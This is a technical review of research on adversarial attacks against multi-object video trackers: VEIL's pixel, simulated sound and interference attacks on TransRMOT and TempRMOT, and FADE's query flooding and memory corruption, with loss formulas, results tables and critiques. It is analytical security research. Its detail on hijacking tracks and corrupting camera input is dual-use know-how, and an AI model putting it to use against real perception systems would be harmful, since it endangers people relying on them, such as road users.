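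| Tracker and input | HOTA | DetA | AssA | Identity switches (%) | Switches right after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransRMOT, clean | 69.66 | 65.30 | 71.90 | 6.13 | 0 |
| TransRMOT, altered pixels | 56.26 | 59.50 | 51.86 | 9.30 | 60.82 |
| TransRMOT, simulated sound | 59.79 | 61.88 | 56.69 | 8.63 | 54.07 |
| TransRMOT, simulated interference | 56.67 | 59.22 | 53.32 | 8.94 | 60.56 |
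| TempRMOT, clean | 68.70 | 66.60 | 67.65 | 0.24 | 0 |
| TempRMOT, altered pixels | 49.89 | 47.80 | 46.55 | 4.32 | 41.07 |
| TempRMOT, simulated sound | 56.87 | 55.08 | 55.69 | 2.53 | 12.60 |
| TempRMOT, simulated interference | 51.52 | 49.72 | 51.30 | 3.20 | 14.73 |

Altering pixels lowered TempRMOT's HOTA by 18.8 points and TransRMOT's by 13.4, and Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that TempRMOT degrades more sharply. But the attack on TempRMOT altered more than twice as many frames and added the memory loss to the referring loss, so these averages can't show which tracker is more vulnerable.

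When a tracker briefly loses an object, giving it a new ID afterwards can lower the score far more than the missing boxes do. Suppose a tracker follows one car perfectly through 100 frames, except that it loses the car in frames 50 and 51. If the car comes back under its old ID, DetA and AssA are both 0.98. If it comes back under a new ID, DetA is still 0.98, but AssA drops to 0.49 and HOTA to 0.69.

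### Wrong car, lost car or new number

TransRMOT's AssA fell by 20.03 points and its DetA by only 5.80, much like the pattern when a car returns under a new number. This is odd for an attack that used the referring loss, which is supposed to promote a wrong object and suppress the right one. In the earlier worked example, swapping the two white cars in the output hurt DetA more than AssA, leaving them at 0.33 and 0.50. Most likely the altered pixels made TransRMOT drop objects and pick them up again under new numbers, which is an effective attack but not quite the one the loss was meant to produce.

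TempRMOT lost similar amounts of AssA (21.11 points) and DetA (18.80). In the worked example, DetA and AssA are equal both when the parked car's track jumps to the moving car and when the tracker loses the parked car. So we can't tell from these scores whether a user would have seen a box around the wrong object or no box. The switch rate doesn't distinguish the two failures either, since neither adds a switch.

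Bouzidi and colleagues also report identity precision and identity recall, which come closer to an answer. For both measures, each true object is paired with at most one identity number for the whole video. Identity precision is the share of the tracker's boxes that lie on the right object under the paired number. Identity recall is the share of true boxes that have such a match. The values for the five failures in the worked example are below.

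| What happens from frame 6 on | Identity precision | Identity recall |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 jumps to the moving car | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The parked car drops out and the moving car appears under its own number | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The parked car is lost | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The parked car continues under a new number | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The parked car continues and the moving car joins the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |

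High precision with low recall suggests that a tracker is losing objects. TempRMOT came close to this pattern under the simulated camera attacks, where its precision fell from 0.98 to 0.89, while its recall fell from 0.98 to 0.73 with sound and to 0.70 with interference. With altered pixels, precision fell to 0.72 and recall to 0.64, so many more of the remaining boxes were on the wrong object or had the wrong ID number. The scores don't distinguish between these two errors.

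The paper's figures for identity precision, identity recall and IDF1 contradict each other. IDF1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so if both are 0.98, it has to be about 98 out of 100, but the clean value for TempRMOT is 69.20. Averaging over videos can't produce a gap that wide. At least one of the three columns is wrong or mislabeled.

### Clean scores that are too high

VEIL's clean scores are higher than those in the trackers' own papers. For TempRMOT on Refer-KITTI, VEIL reports a clean HOTA of 68.70, while Zhang and colleagues report 52.21. For TransRMOT, VEIL reports 69.66, while Zhang and colleagues report 46.56, and Pai and colleagues got 45.76 when they reran it in 2026 on the official list of 150 test expressions. Even under attack, TransRMOT scores 56.26 in VEIL, which is higher than the 54.00 that Hu and colleagues report for YesTrack on clean video.

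TempRMOT scores higher in the VEIL experiments than in its own paper, almost entirely because of detection. Its AssA of 67.65 is close to the paper's 66.75, but its DetA is 66.60 instead of 40.95. The two trackers also rank differently on identity association. Zhang and colleagues report TempRMOT well ahead of TransRMOT, but TransRMOT has the higher clean AssA in the VEIL experiments.

Several things could explain this. Bouzidi and colleagues may have scored short clips around the attack, or chosen expressions that both trackers handle well. They may have included training videos. The only video they name, 0016, isn't among the test videos listed in iKUN's public code (0005, 0011 and 0013), which leaves it in the training set. They may also have ignored boxes around visible objects that don't fit the description, which standard RMOT scoring counts as false positives. The last possibility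 would matter most, because a tracker could then add the wrong car to its output without lowering its DetA.

The score drops within the VEIL paper are still meaningful, since the clean and attacked runs presumably share one scoring method. But the attacked scores can't be reliably compared with another paper's results, and a tracker may respond differently to an attack on video it did not see in training.

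### One to five altered frames

Bouzidi and colleagues tested the effect of attack length by altering one to five consecutive frames of video 0016, using the query "Track persons wearing pants".

| Altered frames | TransRMOT: HOTA | TempRMOT: HOTA | TransRMOT: switches (%) | TempRMOT: switches (%) | TransRMOT: switches right after (%) | TempRMOT: switches right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
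| 0 | 73.09 | 89.34 | 10.43 | 3.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.60 | 59.58 | 13.99 | 5.00 | 47.17 | 7.89 |
| 2 | 44.66 | 45.53 | 13.50 | 12.45 | 71.67 | 28.12 |
| 3 | 34.46 | 39.88 | 16.69 | 13.03 | 78.57 | 26.09 |
| 4 | 33.57 | 37.61 | 14.72 | 13.53 | 89.09 | 42.86 |
| 5 | 36.69 | 35.33 | 16.38 | 16.52 | 86.44 | 23.81 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that memory helps a tracker recover from a brief attack but prolongs the effects of a sustained one. After one bad frame, TempRMOT can still use clean entries in its memory to correct the error. They argue that after five bad frames, corrupted entries have displaced the clean ones, and the tracker continues to use them after the attack ends.

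The identity switches fit the claim about brief attacks. After one altered frame, TempRMOT's overall switch rate rose by 1.42 points, compared with 3.56 for TransRMOT. Right after the attack, the rates were 7.89 per cent for TempRMOT and 47.17 per cent for TransRMOT. But TempRMOT's HOTA score fell by 29.76 points after one altered frame, compared with 22.49 for TransRMOT. It fell more at every length of attack, both in points and as a share of the clean score. TempRMOT's score was still the higher of the two for up to four altered frames because it started 16 points higher.

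Most of the damage seems to come too early to be explained by altered frames crowding clean ones out of the memory. If the memory holds eight frames, as Bouzidi and colleagues state, six are still clean after two altered frames. But by then TempRMOT had already lost 43.81 of the 54.01 points it lost in the five-frame attack. The damage may have reached later frames through the object queries, which TempRMOT also passes directly from frame to frame. Or the memory may have held only four frames, TempRMOT's usual setting for Refer-KITTI, in which case two altered frames would have filled half of it.

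TransRMOT has no track memory, yet altering one frame lowered its score by more than 22 points on the same video. Lasting damage therefore does not prove that an attack has corrupted a memory.

These results also come from only one video and one query, and they are not typical. Five altered frames lowered TempRMOT's score by 54 points here, compared with an average of 19 in the main experiment, and two altered frames lowered TransRMOT's by 28 points instead of 13. The query is a poor test of whether a tracker follows the wrong object, because "persons wearing pants" probably fits most of the pedestrians in view. The switch rates also seem to be based on small counts. Every rate in the last two columns equals a simple fraction with a denominator of 60 or less. For example, 7.89 per cent is 3 out of 38, and 28.12 per cent is 9 out of 32. If those are the real counts, one more switch would change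 a rate by about two to five points. That may be why TempRMOT's rate right after the attack falls from 42.86 to 23.81 per cent when a fifth altered frame is added.

### Memory length as a defence

Bouzidi and colleagues then kept the attack at two frames and varied TempRMOT's memory from two to eight frames, using the same video and query. They list the HOTA under attack and the drop in HOTA, which add up to the clean score. The last column below shows how much of the memory the altered frames would fill just after the attack.

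| Memory length (frames) | Clean HOTA | Attacked HOTA | Loss | Altered share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.33 | 43.06 | 38.27 | 100% |
| 3 | 80.42 | 43.37 | 37.05 | 67% |
| 4 | 88.18 | 44.56 | 43.62 | 50% |
| 5 | 80.33 | 54.84 | 25.49 | 40% |
| 6 | 80.41 | 54.48 | 25.93 | 33% |
| 7 | 80.47 | 50.99 | 29.48 | 29% |
| 8 | 80.36 | 58.04 | 22.32 | 25% |

Bouzidi and colleagues describe robustness as directly proportional to memory length, which overstates the relationship. The scores barely change between two and four frames, jump ten points at five, then drift down before rising again at eight. The jump comes when clean entries in the memory begin to outnumber altered ones. Perhaps TempRMOT can recover as long as most of its memory is clean, though one video is weak evidence for such a rule.

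The eight-frame row doesn't match the previous experiment, although two altered frames and an eight-frame memory should give the same result in both. HOTA is 58.04 here but was 45.53 before, and the switch rate right after the attack is 7.89 per cent here but was 28.12 per cent before. The new row is much closer to the earlier result for one altered frame, which had a HOTA of 59.58 and the same switch rate of 7.89 per cent. Bouzidi and colleagues may have altered only one frame in this run. If they did so only at length eight, the apparent advantage of the longest memory is partly due to a shorter attack. That would not explain why the clean score fell from 89.34 to 80.36 with the same video, query and memory length.

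A longer memory would be easy to try. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened TempRMOT's memory after training from five frames to eight, its clean HOTA on Refer-KITTI-V2 rose slightly, from 34.72 to 35.04. A few more stored frames should add little delay, since the whole temporal module adds only about 7 milliseconds to a pass of 137, though Bouzidi and colleagues warn that a longer memory slows the tracker down. The main drawback is that bad entries also stay longer. Two altered frames would make up only a tenth of a 20-frame memory, but they would stay in it for two seconds. An attacker who can alter frames for longer than that can still fill the whole memory.

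Bouzidi and colleagues suggest two other defences but built neither. Selective weighting would make the tracker rely less on stored frames that look unreliable, and deliberate forgetting would delete those frames before newer ones push them out. Both need a test for bad frames. A natural test is how far an object's stored vector jumps from one frame to the next, because VEIL's continuity term is meant to cause large jumps. But a car that turns or comes out from behind a lorry may also cause a jump, and a tracker that discards those frames would lose the evidence it needs for words like "turning". An attacker who knows the test can also add it to the loss and look for a perturbation that shifts the vectors gradually, so a fair evaluation would have to include such an attacker.

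### Missing comparisons

The simplest missing control is random noise. If Bouzidi and colleagues had also changed the same frames by up to 8/255 per pixel value in random directions, the difference in HOTA between the noise and the attack would measure what PGD contributed. Random noise this faint probably does little to either tracker, but its effect needs to be measured because the clean scores are unexplained and only one video is described in detail.

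They also don't compare VEIL with any other attack. They argue that earlier attacks on trackers don't suit these models, because those attacks target separate detection and matching modules that an end-to-end tracker doesn't have. That is a fair reason to leave out those methods, but a plain PGD attack that lowers every object's class score, or one that reverses all the referring labels, would run on both trackers. Without such a comparison, the paper's claim of "significantly higher success rates" is unsupported.

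The most serious gap is that Bouzidi and colleagues report no run with the referring loss alone. They write that this loss alone has a limited effect on TempRMOT and that the memory loss makes the difference. As evidence for the limited effect, they cite a switch rate of 41.07 per cent right after the attack, but in their results that is the rate for the combined attack. They also didn't test the five memory terms separately, although the continuity term, as printed, has the wrong sign for the printed update. The experiments show that some perturbation within the budget badly damages TempRMOT, but not that it does so by corrupting the tracker's memory.

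Each perturbation was tested only on the tracker it was computed for, and never with a reworded expression. Bouzidi and colleagues list transfer to new domains and the computation required among the open questions. For now, VEIL's results apply to an attacker who has the exact model and knows the user's words.

### Sound and a stabilised camera

When Bouzidi and colleagues simulated an attack on the camera with sound, TempRMOT's HOTA fell to 56.87 and TransRMOT's to 59.79.

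Many cameras have an image stabiliser that relies on tiny motion sensors. Inside each sensor, a small mass shifts when the camera moves. Sound near the mass's natural frequency can make it vibrate even when the camera is still. The stabiliser then shifts the lens or the image to correct for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. The blur follows straight lines if the false movement is sideways and arcs if it is a rotation.

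Ji, Cheng and colleagues, in *Poltergeist*, tested this with real sound and a smartphone in a moving car. They recorded 12 five-second videos and ran an ordinary object detector, Faster R-CNN, on each of the 1,800 images. The attack succeeded in 98.3 per cent of images when the aim was to hide an object, 43.7 per cent when it was to make the detector report an object that wasn't there, and 43.1 per cent when it was to make it mistake one kind of object for another. The last figure varied from 15.0 to 81.4 per cent between scenes. Blur is evidently much better at hiding objects than at making the detector mistake one for another, so in the street with the two white cars, sound would more easily make a tracker lose the parked car than select the moving one. TempRMOT's high identity precision and lower recall under simulated sound are consistent with this.

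Sound seems to be a much weaker attack when it shakes the lens directly than when it disrupts a stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed a webcam with no stabiliser directly to a loudspeaker and played audible tones while it filmed 100 photographs on a monitor. At the worst pitches, the detection rate of YOLO11, a fast object detector, fell by nearly 10 per cent. This rate is the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, whether or not they are correct, so it isn't comparable with the success rates of Ji and colleagues.

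### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can use interference to corrupt the image as it leaves the sensor. A colour sensor has a filter over each light-sensitive cell, and rows of red and green filters alternate with rows of green and blue ones. The sensor sends the image row by row down a cable, which can act as an antenna, and strong interference changes some of the bits. Many cameras discard a row that fails its error check and move the next rows up to fill the gap. The software then treats a red-and-green row as a green-and-blue one, and a strip of false colour appears across the picture.

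The attacker's control over the image depends on the sensor. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), earlier researchers could inject chosen patterns into images from CCD sensors, including a white car that did not exist. On CMOS sensors, the other widely used type, the attack usually produces coloured stripes, which can degrade the image of the parked car but can't add a second car.

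Electromagnetic interference affects some detectors much more than others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, photographed 94 street scenes with and without real interference and scored three detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. After training on the clean photographs, YOLOv8's score fell from 68.0 to 31.1 under interference, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 67.6 to 50.5. The score of Co-DETR, a transformer, fell only from 90.3 to 88.4.

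TransRMOT and TempRMOT are transformers too, but VEIL's simulated interference lowered their HOTA by 13.0 and 17.2 points, respectively. For TransRMOT, the drop was almost as large as under the pixel attack. One possible reason is that nobody had optimised the real stripes against Co-DETR, while VEIL's attacker adjusts the stripes to the tracker. Another is that a missed car can affect a tracker's output for longer. The tracker may give the car a new number for the rest of the video, whereas a detector that misses a car in one photograph can still find it in the next.

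Bouzidi and colleagues follow the stripe simulation in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which swaps colour values between neighbouring rows. Liao and colleagues compared the simulation with 300 images from a real attack, placing the same number of simulated stripes in the same positions. Across a dozen detectors, the losses from real and simulated stripes did not differ significantly. This suggests that the simulated stripes are reasonably realistic, although it doesn't prove that they have the same effect as real ones.

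The same work shows why VEIL's camera attacks need their own control. Liao and colleagues divided thousands of driving photographs into four equal groups, left one clean and added stripes to the other three, without optimising them against any detector. On clear-weather pictures, the driving model YOLOP scored 0.755 out of 1 in the clean group and 0.255 in the group with the most stripes. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated high-intensity attacks. They don't report what unoptimised blur or stripes of the same strength would have done to the trackers, so optimising for VEIL's losses may have added little to the damage. It is also unclear whether the 8/255 budget applied to these attacks. If it did, the stripes were much fainter than real ones.

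The hardware studies scored single images and did not measure tracking. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues later repeated both simulations on trackers without language, but they didn't attack a real camera either. An attacker using a loudspeaker against a real camera can't compute a new perturbation for each frame. Ji and colleagues calculated the sound from one clear picture and kept that sound unchanged for the whole recording. But such an attack lasts much longer than VEIL's. Their recordings ran for 150 images, enough to replace an eight-frame memory many times over, so a crude blur might harm TempRMOT as much as five carefully altered frames.

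## FADE: attacking a tracker's memory of identities

A referring tracker under attack can lose the right car because it no longer matches the description to the car or because the car's track has broken, and VEIL's results don't separate the two. Trackers that follow every object and take no description can fail only in the second way, so attacks on them show how easily a tracker loses identities when no language is involved. All the results below come from such trackers, on videos of pedestrians except for one set of driving clips.

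### Trackers that detect first and link afterwards

Older trackers detect objects in each frame, then match the detected boxes to existing tracks in a separate linking step. This step usually relies on a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position and speed and predicts where its box should appear next.

Hiding an object from the detector does little harm to such a tracker, because the tracker keeps a track for a while after losing the object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) uses recommended settings for video at 30 frames a second, under which the tracker deletes a track after 60 frames without a match and starts a new one after six frames of steady detections. An attacker who only hides a car must therefore fool the detector for 60 frames in a row.

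Their own attack, tracker hijacking, moves the box instead. A perturbed patch on the back of a car makes the detector replace the car's box with a similar one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to the predicted position to match the car's track, and the Kalman filter estimates a sideways speed from the shift. When the attack stops, the filter predicts that the track will continue along the false path, so the real car no longer matches it. The hijacked track can continue for 60 frames, while the real car stays untracked for six. If the target were the parked car in the running example, it would seem to pull out into the road, and a self-driving car behind it might brake hard.

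Jia, Lu and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips, adding the patches digitally. With three attacked frames, nearly every attempt succeeded, compared with at most 25 per cent of attempts with attacks that only hide the object. With one frame, the success rate was 30 or 50 per cent, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections.

*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) removes each true box and surrounds its position with several smaller false ones, for instance four. One false box inherits the person's number, and the others start new tracks. In the next clean frame, the tracker can match the real person to any of these tracks, and the person's number changes if the match is to a new one. The attack needs gradients only from the detector, so the attacker doesn't have to know how the linking step works.

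Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, swap the tracks of two people whose boxes overlap. One of their targets, FairMOT, stores an appearance vector $a$ for each track and compares it with the vector $f$ of each detected person. For persons 1 and 2, the attacker lowers

$$\cos(a_1,f_1)+\cos(a_2,f_2)-\cos(a_1,f_2)-\cos(a_2,f_1),$$

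so that each person comes to resemble the other's track. A second loss moves each detected centre towards the place where the tracker expects the other person. Once the swap has happened, the tracker updates each track with the wrong person's appearance and position, so clean frames reinforce the error. In one example the swap lasted until the end of the video.

Tracklet-Switch succeeded for 91 per cent of eligible people on MOT17, a standard set of pedestrian videos, and for 95 to 96 per cent on MOT20, which shows dense crowds. It needed to attack about four frames per person. Against ByteTrack, a tracker that links by motion alone, tracker hijacking succeeded for only 68 per cent on MOT17 and 59 per cent on MOT20. Lin and colleagues also tested random noise, a control that VEIL lacks, and it succeeded for less than five per cent of people on ByteTrack.

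These attacks may depend on particular settings. *BankTweak* reports that a tracker's operator can easily counter earlier attacks by adjusting the distance limits in the linking step. It proposes corrupting the stored appearance vectors while leaving the boxes in place. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues object that the attacker would have to write noise directly into the tracker's internal vectors.

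### Trackers that carry queries from frame to frame

*MOTR* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tracker without a separate linking step. It uses the track queries that TransRMOT later adopted, an approach that *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) calls tracking-by-query. The tracker has no Kalman filter to attack, but an error in a query vector passes directly into the next frame.

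FADE attacks this kind of tracker. Bouzidi and colleagues tested it on MOTR and four related trackers. MOTRv2 adds boxes from an external detector, and CO-MOT changes how training assigns objects to queries. MeMOTR adds a long-term memory for each object, and Samba keeps its memory in a state-space model, a network that compresses the past into a state and updates it frame by frame.

The attacker has the model's parameters and uses PGD with the same pixel budget as VEIL, 8/255, but usually changes only one frame. Fifty steps take about three seconds on a consumer graphics card. FADE has two versions, query flooding and memory corruption, each with its own loss. The attacker tries to reduce every term below.

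### Query flooding

Bouzidi and colleagues assume that a tracker has a fixed number of places for track queries and fills them with the highest-scoring candidates. Flooding turns unused queries into false tracks that take those places. The first term raises their class scores $c_i$ towards 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{flood}}=\operatorname{mean}_i\,(1-c_i)^2 .$$

Suppose a tracker has five places and follows five people, with scores of 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62. The attack raises the scores of four unused queries to 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The five highest of the nine scores are now 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and three of these belong to false candidates. The tracker drops the people with scores of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.62, although their scores never changed.

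A false track that vanishes in the next frame would do limited harm, so two more terms make the false queries resemble real ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cost}}=-\operatorname{mean}_j\log\sum_i e^{-C(i,j)},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{siphon}}=-\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\cos\big(h_i^{t},h_j^{t-1}\big).$$

$C(i,j)$ measures how badly false query $i$ fits real object $j$. The first expression is a smooth version of the smallest misfit, so lowering it puts a false query on top of each real object. The second makes the false query's vector $h_i^t$ point the same way as a real track's vector from the previous frame. The attacker doesn't need the true boxes. When Bouzidi and colleagues used the tracker's own predictions instead, HOTA changed by less than one point on every tracker.

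The weakness in this account is its assumption that the number of places is fixed. Zeng and colleagues write that MOTR's set of track queries varies in length. MOTR adds any new object whose score passes a threshold, and removes a track only after its score has stayed below another threshold for several frames. With a threshold of 0.6, all nine queries in the example would survive. Bouzidi and colleagues give no value for the budget in any of the five trackers. They also describe the cost term as deceiving the matching between queries and objects, but MOTR performs that matching only in training.

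Flooding could still work by blocking detections. Zeng and colleagues explain that track queries suppress detect queries for objects the tracker already follows, which prevents duplicates. A false track query on a real person might therefore stop the tracker from detecting that person again.

### Memory corruption

The second version of FADE creates no false tracks. It attacks the vectors of the real ones with two terms:

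$$\mathcal L_{\text{decorr}}=\operatorname{mean}_i\cos\big(h_i^{t},h_i^{t-1}\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{erase}}=\operatorname{mean}_i\lVert h_i^{t}\rVert^2 .$$

The decorrelation term turns an object's present vector away from its past one. If a person's vector was $(1,0)$ in the last frame and would normally be $(0.98,0.20)$ now, the cosine between them is 0.98. An attack that changes the present vector to $(0.10,0.99)$ lowers the cosine to 0.10, leaving little of the old direction for the tracker to recognise. The erasure term shrinks the vector towards zero, which does not by itself change the cosine.

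It is less clear that the attack reaches MeMOTR's long-term memory. Gao and Wang (2023), in *MeMOTR*, update that memory as a running average,

$$M^{t+1}=0.99\,M^{t}+0.01\,O^{t},$$

where $O^t$ is the object's output vector in the current frame. One bad frame therefore contributes only one per cent. Even that happens only if the object's confidence is above 0.5; otherwise the tracker leaves both the memory and the track query unchanged. Bouzidi and colleagues show plots in which the attack makes the stored memories of different people nearly indistinguishable. A single one-per-cent update could hardly do this unless the output vectors were enormous, or the tracker had just started new tracks, whose memory begins as a copy of the current output. The damage more likely passes through the track queries.

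### Results after one attacked frame

The table gives HOTA for the two versions of FADE and for the most damaging of six older attacks in each case. The six are tracker hijacking, the F&F attack, a plain PGD attack, two attacks that degrade the picture (BBA-Blind and BBA-Blur), and Daedalus, which fills a frame with small false detections.

| Tracker and dataset | Clean | Best older attack | Memory corruption | Query flooding |
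|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR, MOT17 | 58.63 | 45.85 | 45.89 | 45.90 |
| MOTRv2, MOT17 | 59.96 | 39.21 | 46.76 | 39.29 |
| MeMOTR, MOT17 | 67.35 | 42.41 | 41.56 | 41.41 |
| Samba, MOT17 | 62.91 | 52.78 | 48.04 | 45.53 |
| CO-MOT, MOT17 | 58.16 | 40.01 | 41.73 | 37.26 |
| MOTR, MOT20 | 55.06 | 35.85 | 40.38 | 42.63 |
| MOTRv2, MOT20 | 59.56 | 29.25 | 56.68 | 29.64 |
| MeMOTR, MOT20 | 69.61 | 44.54 | 37.70 | 57.67 |
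| Samba, MOT20 | 62.49 | 51.63 | 54.91 | 46.85 |
| CO-MOT, MOT20 | 64.31 | 33.49 | 49.28 | 33.37 |

Memory corruption had its largest effect on MeMOTR in the crowded scenes of MOT20, where HOTA fell from 69.61 to 37.70 and the rate of identity switches rose from 0.46 to 4.90. DetA also fell, from 59.19 to 32.86, so the tracker failed to detect many people as well as mixing up identities.

Bouzidi and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that attacks designed for older trackers are not effective against this newer kind. On MOTR with MOT17, Daedalus, tracker hijacking and the F&F attack reduced HOTA to between 45.85 and 46.59, compared with 45.89 for FADE. On MOTR with MOT20, plain PGD did as well as FADE (40.10) and BBA-Blur did clearly better (35.85). FADE beats every older attack by more than three points in only three of the ten rows, all for MeMOTR or Samba. Its advantage over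 older attacks seems to be mostly limited to trackers with an extra memory.

The results are poor evidence that a fixed budget of places is the general weakness behind flooding. If it were, flooding should do more damage on MOT20, which has about 150 people per frame, than on MOT17, which has about 21. MOTRv2 and CO-MOT did lose about ten points more on MOT20, but MeMOTR lost 25.9 points on MOT17 and only 11.9 on MOT20, and MOTR and Samba also lost slightly less on MOT20.

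MOTR's results on MOT17 are strange in another way, because different attacks did nearly the same damage. Under tracker hijacking, the F&F attack, Daedalus and both versions of FADE, its DetA rose slightly, from 49.90 to just over 51, while its AssA fell from 70.38 to between 42 and 44. Almost any disturbance may break MOTR's tracks, or the clean and attacked runs may have differed in some other respect. A run with random noise would help show which, but Bouzidi and colleagues don't report one.

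### Fifteen frames without tracks

In one MOT17 example, Bouzidi and colleagues flooded MeMOTR in frame 10. By frame 11 the tracker had dropped every track, including the false ones. It didn't start tracking people again until frame 25, although every frame after the tenth was clean.

MeMOTR's rules may explain the outage, though nobody has tested this. On MOT17, MeMOTR keeps a lost track for 15 frames before deleting it, exactly the length of the outage. If the attack ruins the track queries and confidence then falls below 0.5, the tracker stops updating them, a rule meant to protect the memory from bad frames, so the ruined vectors stay as they are. They may also keep suppressing the detect queries that would otherwise find the same people, in which case new tracks could begin only after the old ones expire. If this explanation is right, a shorter waiting time would shorten the outage,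 but the tracker would lose more identities when people walk behind obstacles.

A 15-frame outage is too short to explain the average results on full videos. MOT17's 14 videos average roughly 800 frames, so 15 frames are about two per cent of a video. Yet flooding cut MeMOTR's DetA on MOT17 by 40 per cent, from 57.87 to 34.83. Either most outages lasted far longer, or Bouzidi and colleagues attacked each video repeatedly or scored short clips. They don't give the clip length. The scores therefore show that attacking one frame can do lasting damage, but not how much of a long recording it would spoil.

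### Which terms do the damage

Unlike the VEIL experiments, those on FADE include runs with single terms removed, on three trackers with MOT17.

| Loss | CO-MOT | MeMOTR | Samba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.16 | 67.35 | 62.91 |
| Memory corruption, complete | 41.73 | 41.56 | 48.04 |
| Without decorrelation | 53.27 | 51.79 | 61.63 |
| Without erasure | 41.91 | 41.90 | 52.31 |
| Query flooding, complete | 37.26 | 41.41 | 45.53 |
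| Flood term alone | 40.25 | 41.04 | 51.50 |

Without the decorrelation term, Samba scored 61.63, close to its clean score, instead of 48.04. This is good evidence that cutting the similarity between present and past vectors causes most of the damage to Samba. On MeMOTR, erasure alone still lowered the score by more than 15 points, but adding it to decorrelation made almost no difference.

Imitating real tracks contributes less to the flooding attack than its design suggests. On MeMOTR, just raising the scores of unused queries did slightly more damage than the complete loss. Imitation strengthened the attack by three points on CO-MOT and six on Samba. On Samba, the cost term was the useful part, and removing the siphoning term strengthened the attack slightly, to 44.96.

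### Transfer between trackers

Bouzidi and colleagues also computed perturbations on one tracker and used them against the other four, this time over three frames of MOT17. MOTR was again the easiest target. Perturbations computed on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT lowered its HOTA to about 42.8, as did those computed on MOTR itself.

The other trackers held up better. Perturbations computed on a different tracker lowered their scores by 5 to 14 points, while most of those computed on the target itself lowered them by more than 20. MeMOTR fell to 29.10 under its own flooding attack, but only to about 60 under perturbations from MOTR, MOTRv2 or CO-MOT. Perturbations from Samba, the other tracker with an extra memory, lowered it to 55 or 56, so transfer is stronger between similar designs. But plain PGD in a single frame had already lowered MeMOTR to 59.85, so much of the effect of transferred perturbations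 may come simply from disturbing the image.

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare perturbations in advance on a substitute model and use them without delay. But they computed their own perturbations for specific frames. An attacker on a live camera doesn't know the next frame, so they would need one perturbation that works on many frames.

### Colour jitter, smoothing and noise

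Three simple defences alter each attacked frame before it reaches the tracker. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Smoothing applies a slight 3×3-pixel blur. The third defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about three times the most the attacker can change any pixel value. The table gives the highest HOTA among the three defences on MOT17.

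| Tracker | Clean | Memory corruption: undefended | Best defence | Query flooding: undefended | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.63 | 45.89 | 46.38 | 45.90 | 47.18 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.96 | 46.76 | 53.35 | 39.29 | 53.19 |
| MeMOTR | 67.35 | 41.56 | 57.13 | 41.41 | 63.39 |
| Samba | 62.91 | 48.04 | 50.97 | 45.53 | 56.16 |
| CO-MOT | 58.16 | 41.73 | 53.54 | 37.26 | 53.42 |

The defences barely helped MOTR, where noise raised HOTA under memory corruption from 45.89 to 46.38. On MeMOTR under flooding, noise raised HOTA from 41.41 to 63.39, recovering about 85 per cent of the loss. Flooding was easier to undo than memory corruption on every tracker. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest this is because false objects depend on fine patterns that a filter destroys, while memory corruption shifts features that the tracker needs to recognise real people.

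The three defences differed by little more than a point on any tracker. Bouzidi and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is robust. It could equally mean that any small change destroys the carefully computed part of the perturbation, and that the remaining loss comes from the disturbed frame or from the defence. Testing the trackers on clean video with the defences on would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

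Bouzidi and colleagues computed each perturbation against the undefended tracker and applied the filter afterwards, so these tests did not involve an attacker who knew of the defences. An informed attacker could include the blur when computing the gradient, or average the gradient over many random samples of noise and colour changes. The recovery on MeMOTR is therefore an upper estimate of how well these defences would work against such an attacker.

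### What this implies for TransRMOT

Wu and colleagues based TransRMOT on MOTR. Both trackers combine detect queries with track queries from the previous frame, filter them by class score and let the number of track queries vary. TransRMOT also mixes the words into the image features before the decoder and adds a referring branch after it. Nobody has published a test of FADE on TransRMOT or TempRMOT, so everything that follows about them is inference.

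Memory corruption should carry over to TransRMOT most directly, because the two terms of its loss use only query vectors, which TransRMOT also has. The attacker wouldn't need to know the true referents or choose a decoy. The attacker would still need some expression to run the tracker, since the words influence the queries, but the perturbation might also work for other expressions. In the street with the two white cars, the parked car would probably disappear or return under a new number, but the loss has no term that pushes the box onto the moving car.

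TempRMOT could be more exposed than MeMOTR because one attacked frame makes up a quarter of its usual four-frame memory, compared with one per cent of MeMOTR's running average. However, TempRMOT's attention may give that frame less weight.

The effect of flooding is harder to predict, because TransRMOT has no evident cap on track queries. A false track would also need a high referring score to appear in the output, but it might suppress the detection of a real car even with a low score. Training offers some protection, since Zeng and colleagues inserted false tracks while training MOTR so that it would learn to end them, and Zhang and colleagues did the same. But those false tracks were ordinary mistakes, not optimised to resemble real objects.

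TransRMOT has no long-term memory and is closer in design to MOTR than to MeMOTR, so the input filters, blur and noise, would probably help it as little as they helped MOTR.

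## One fixed perturbation against SAM 3, whatever the prompt

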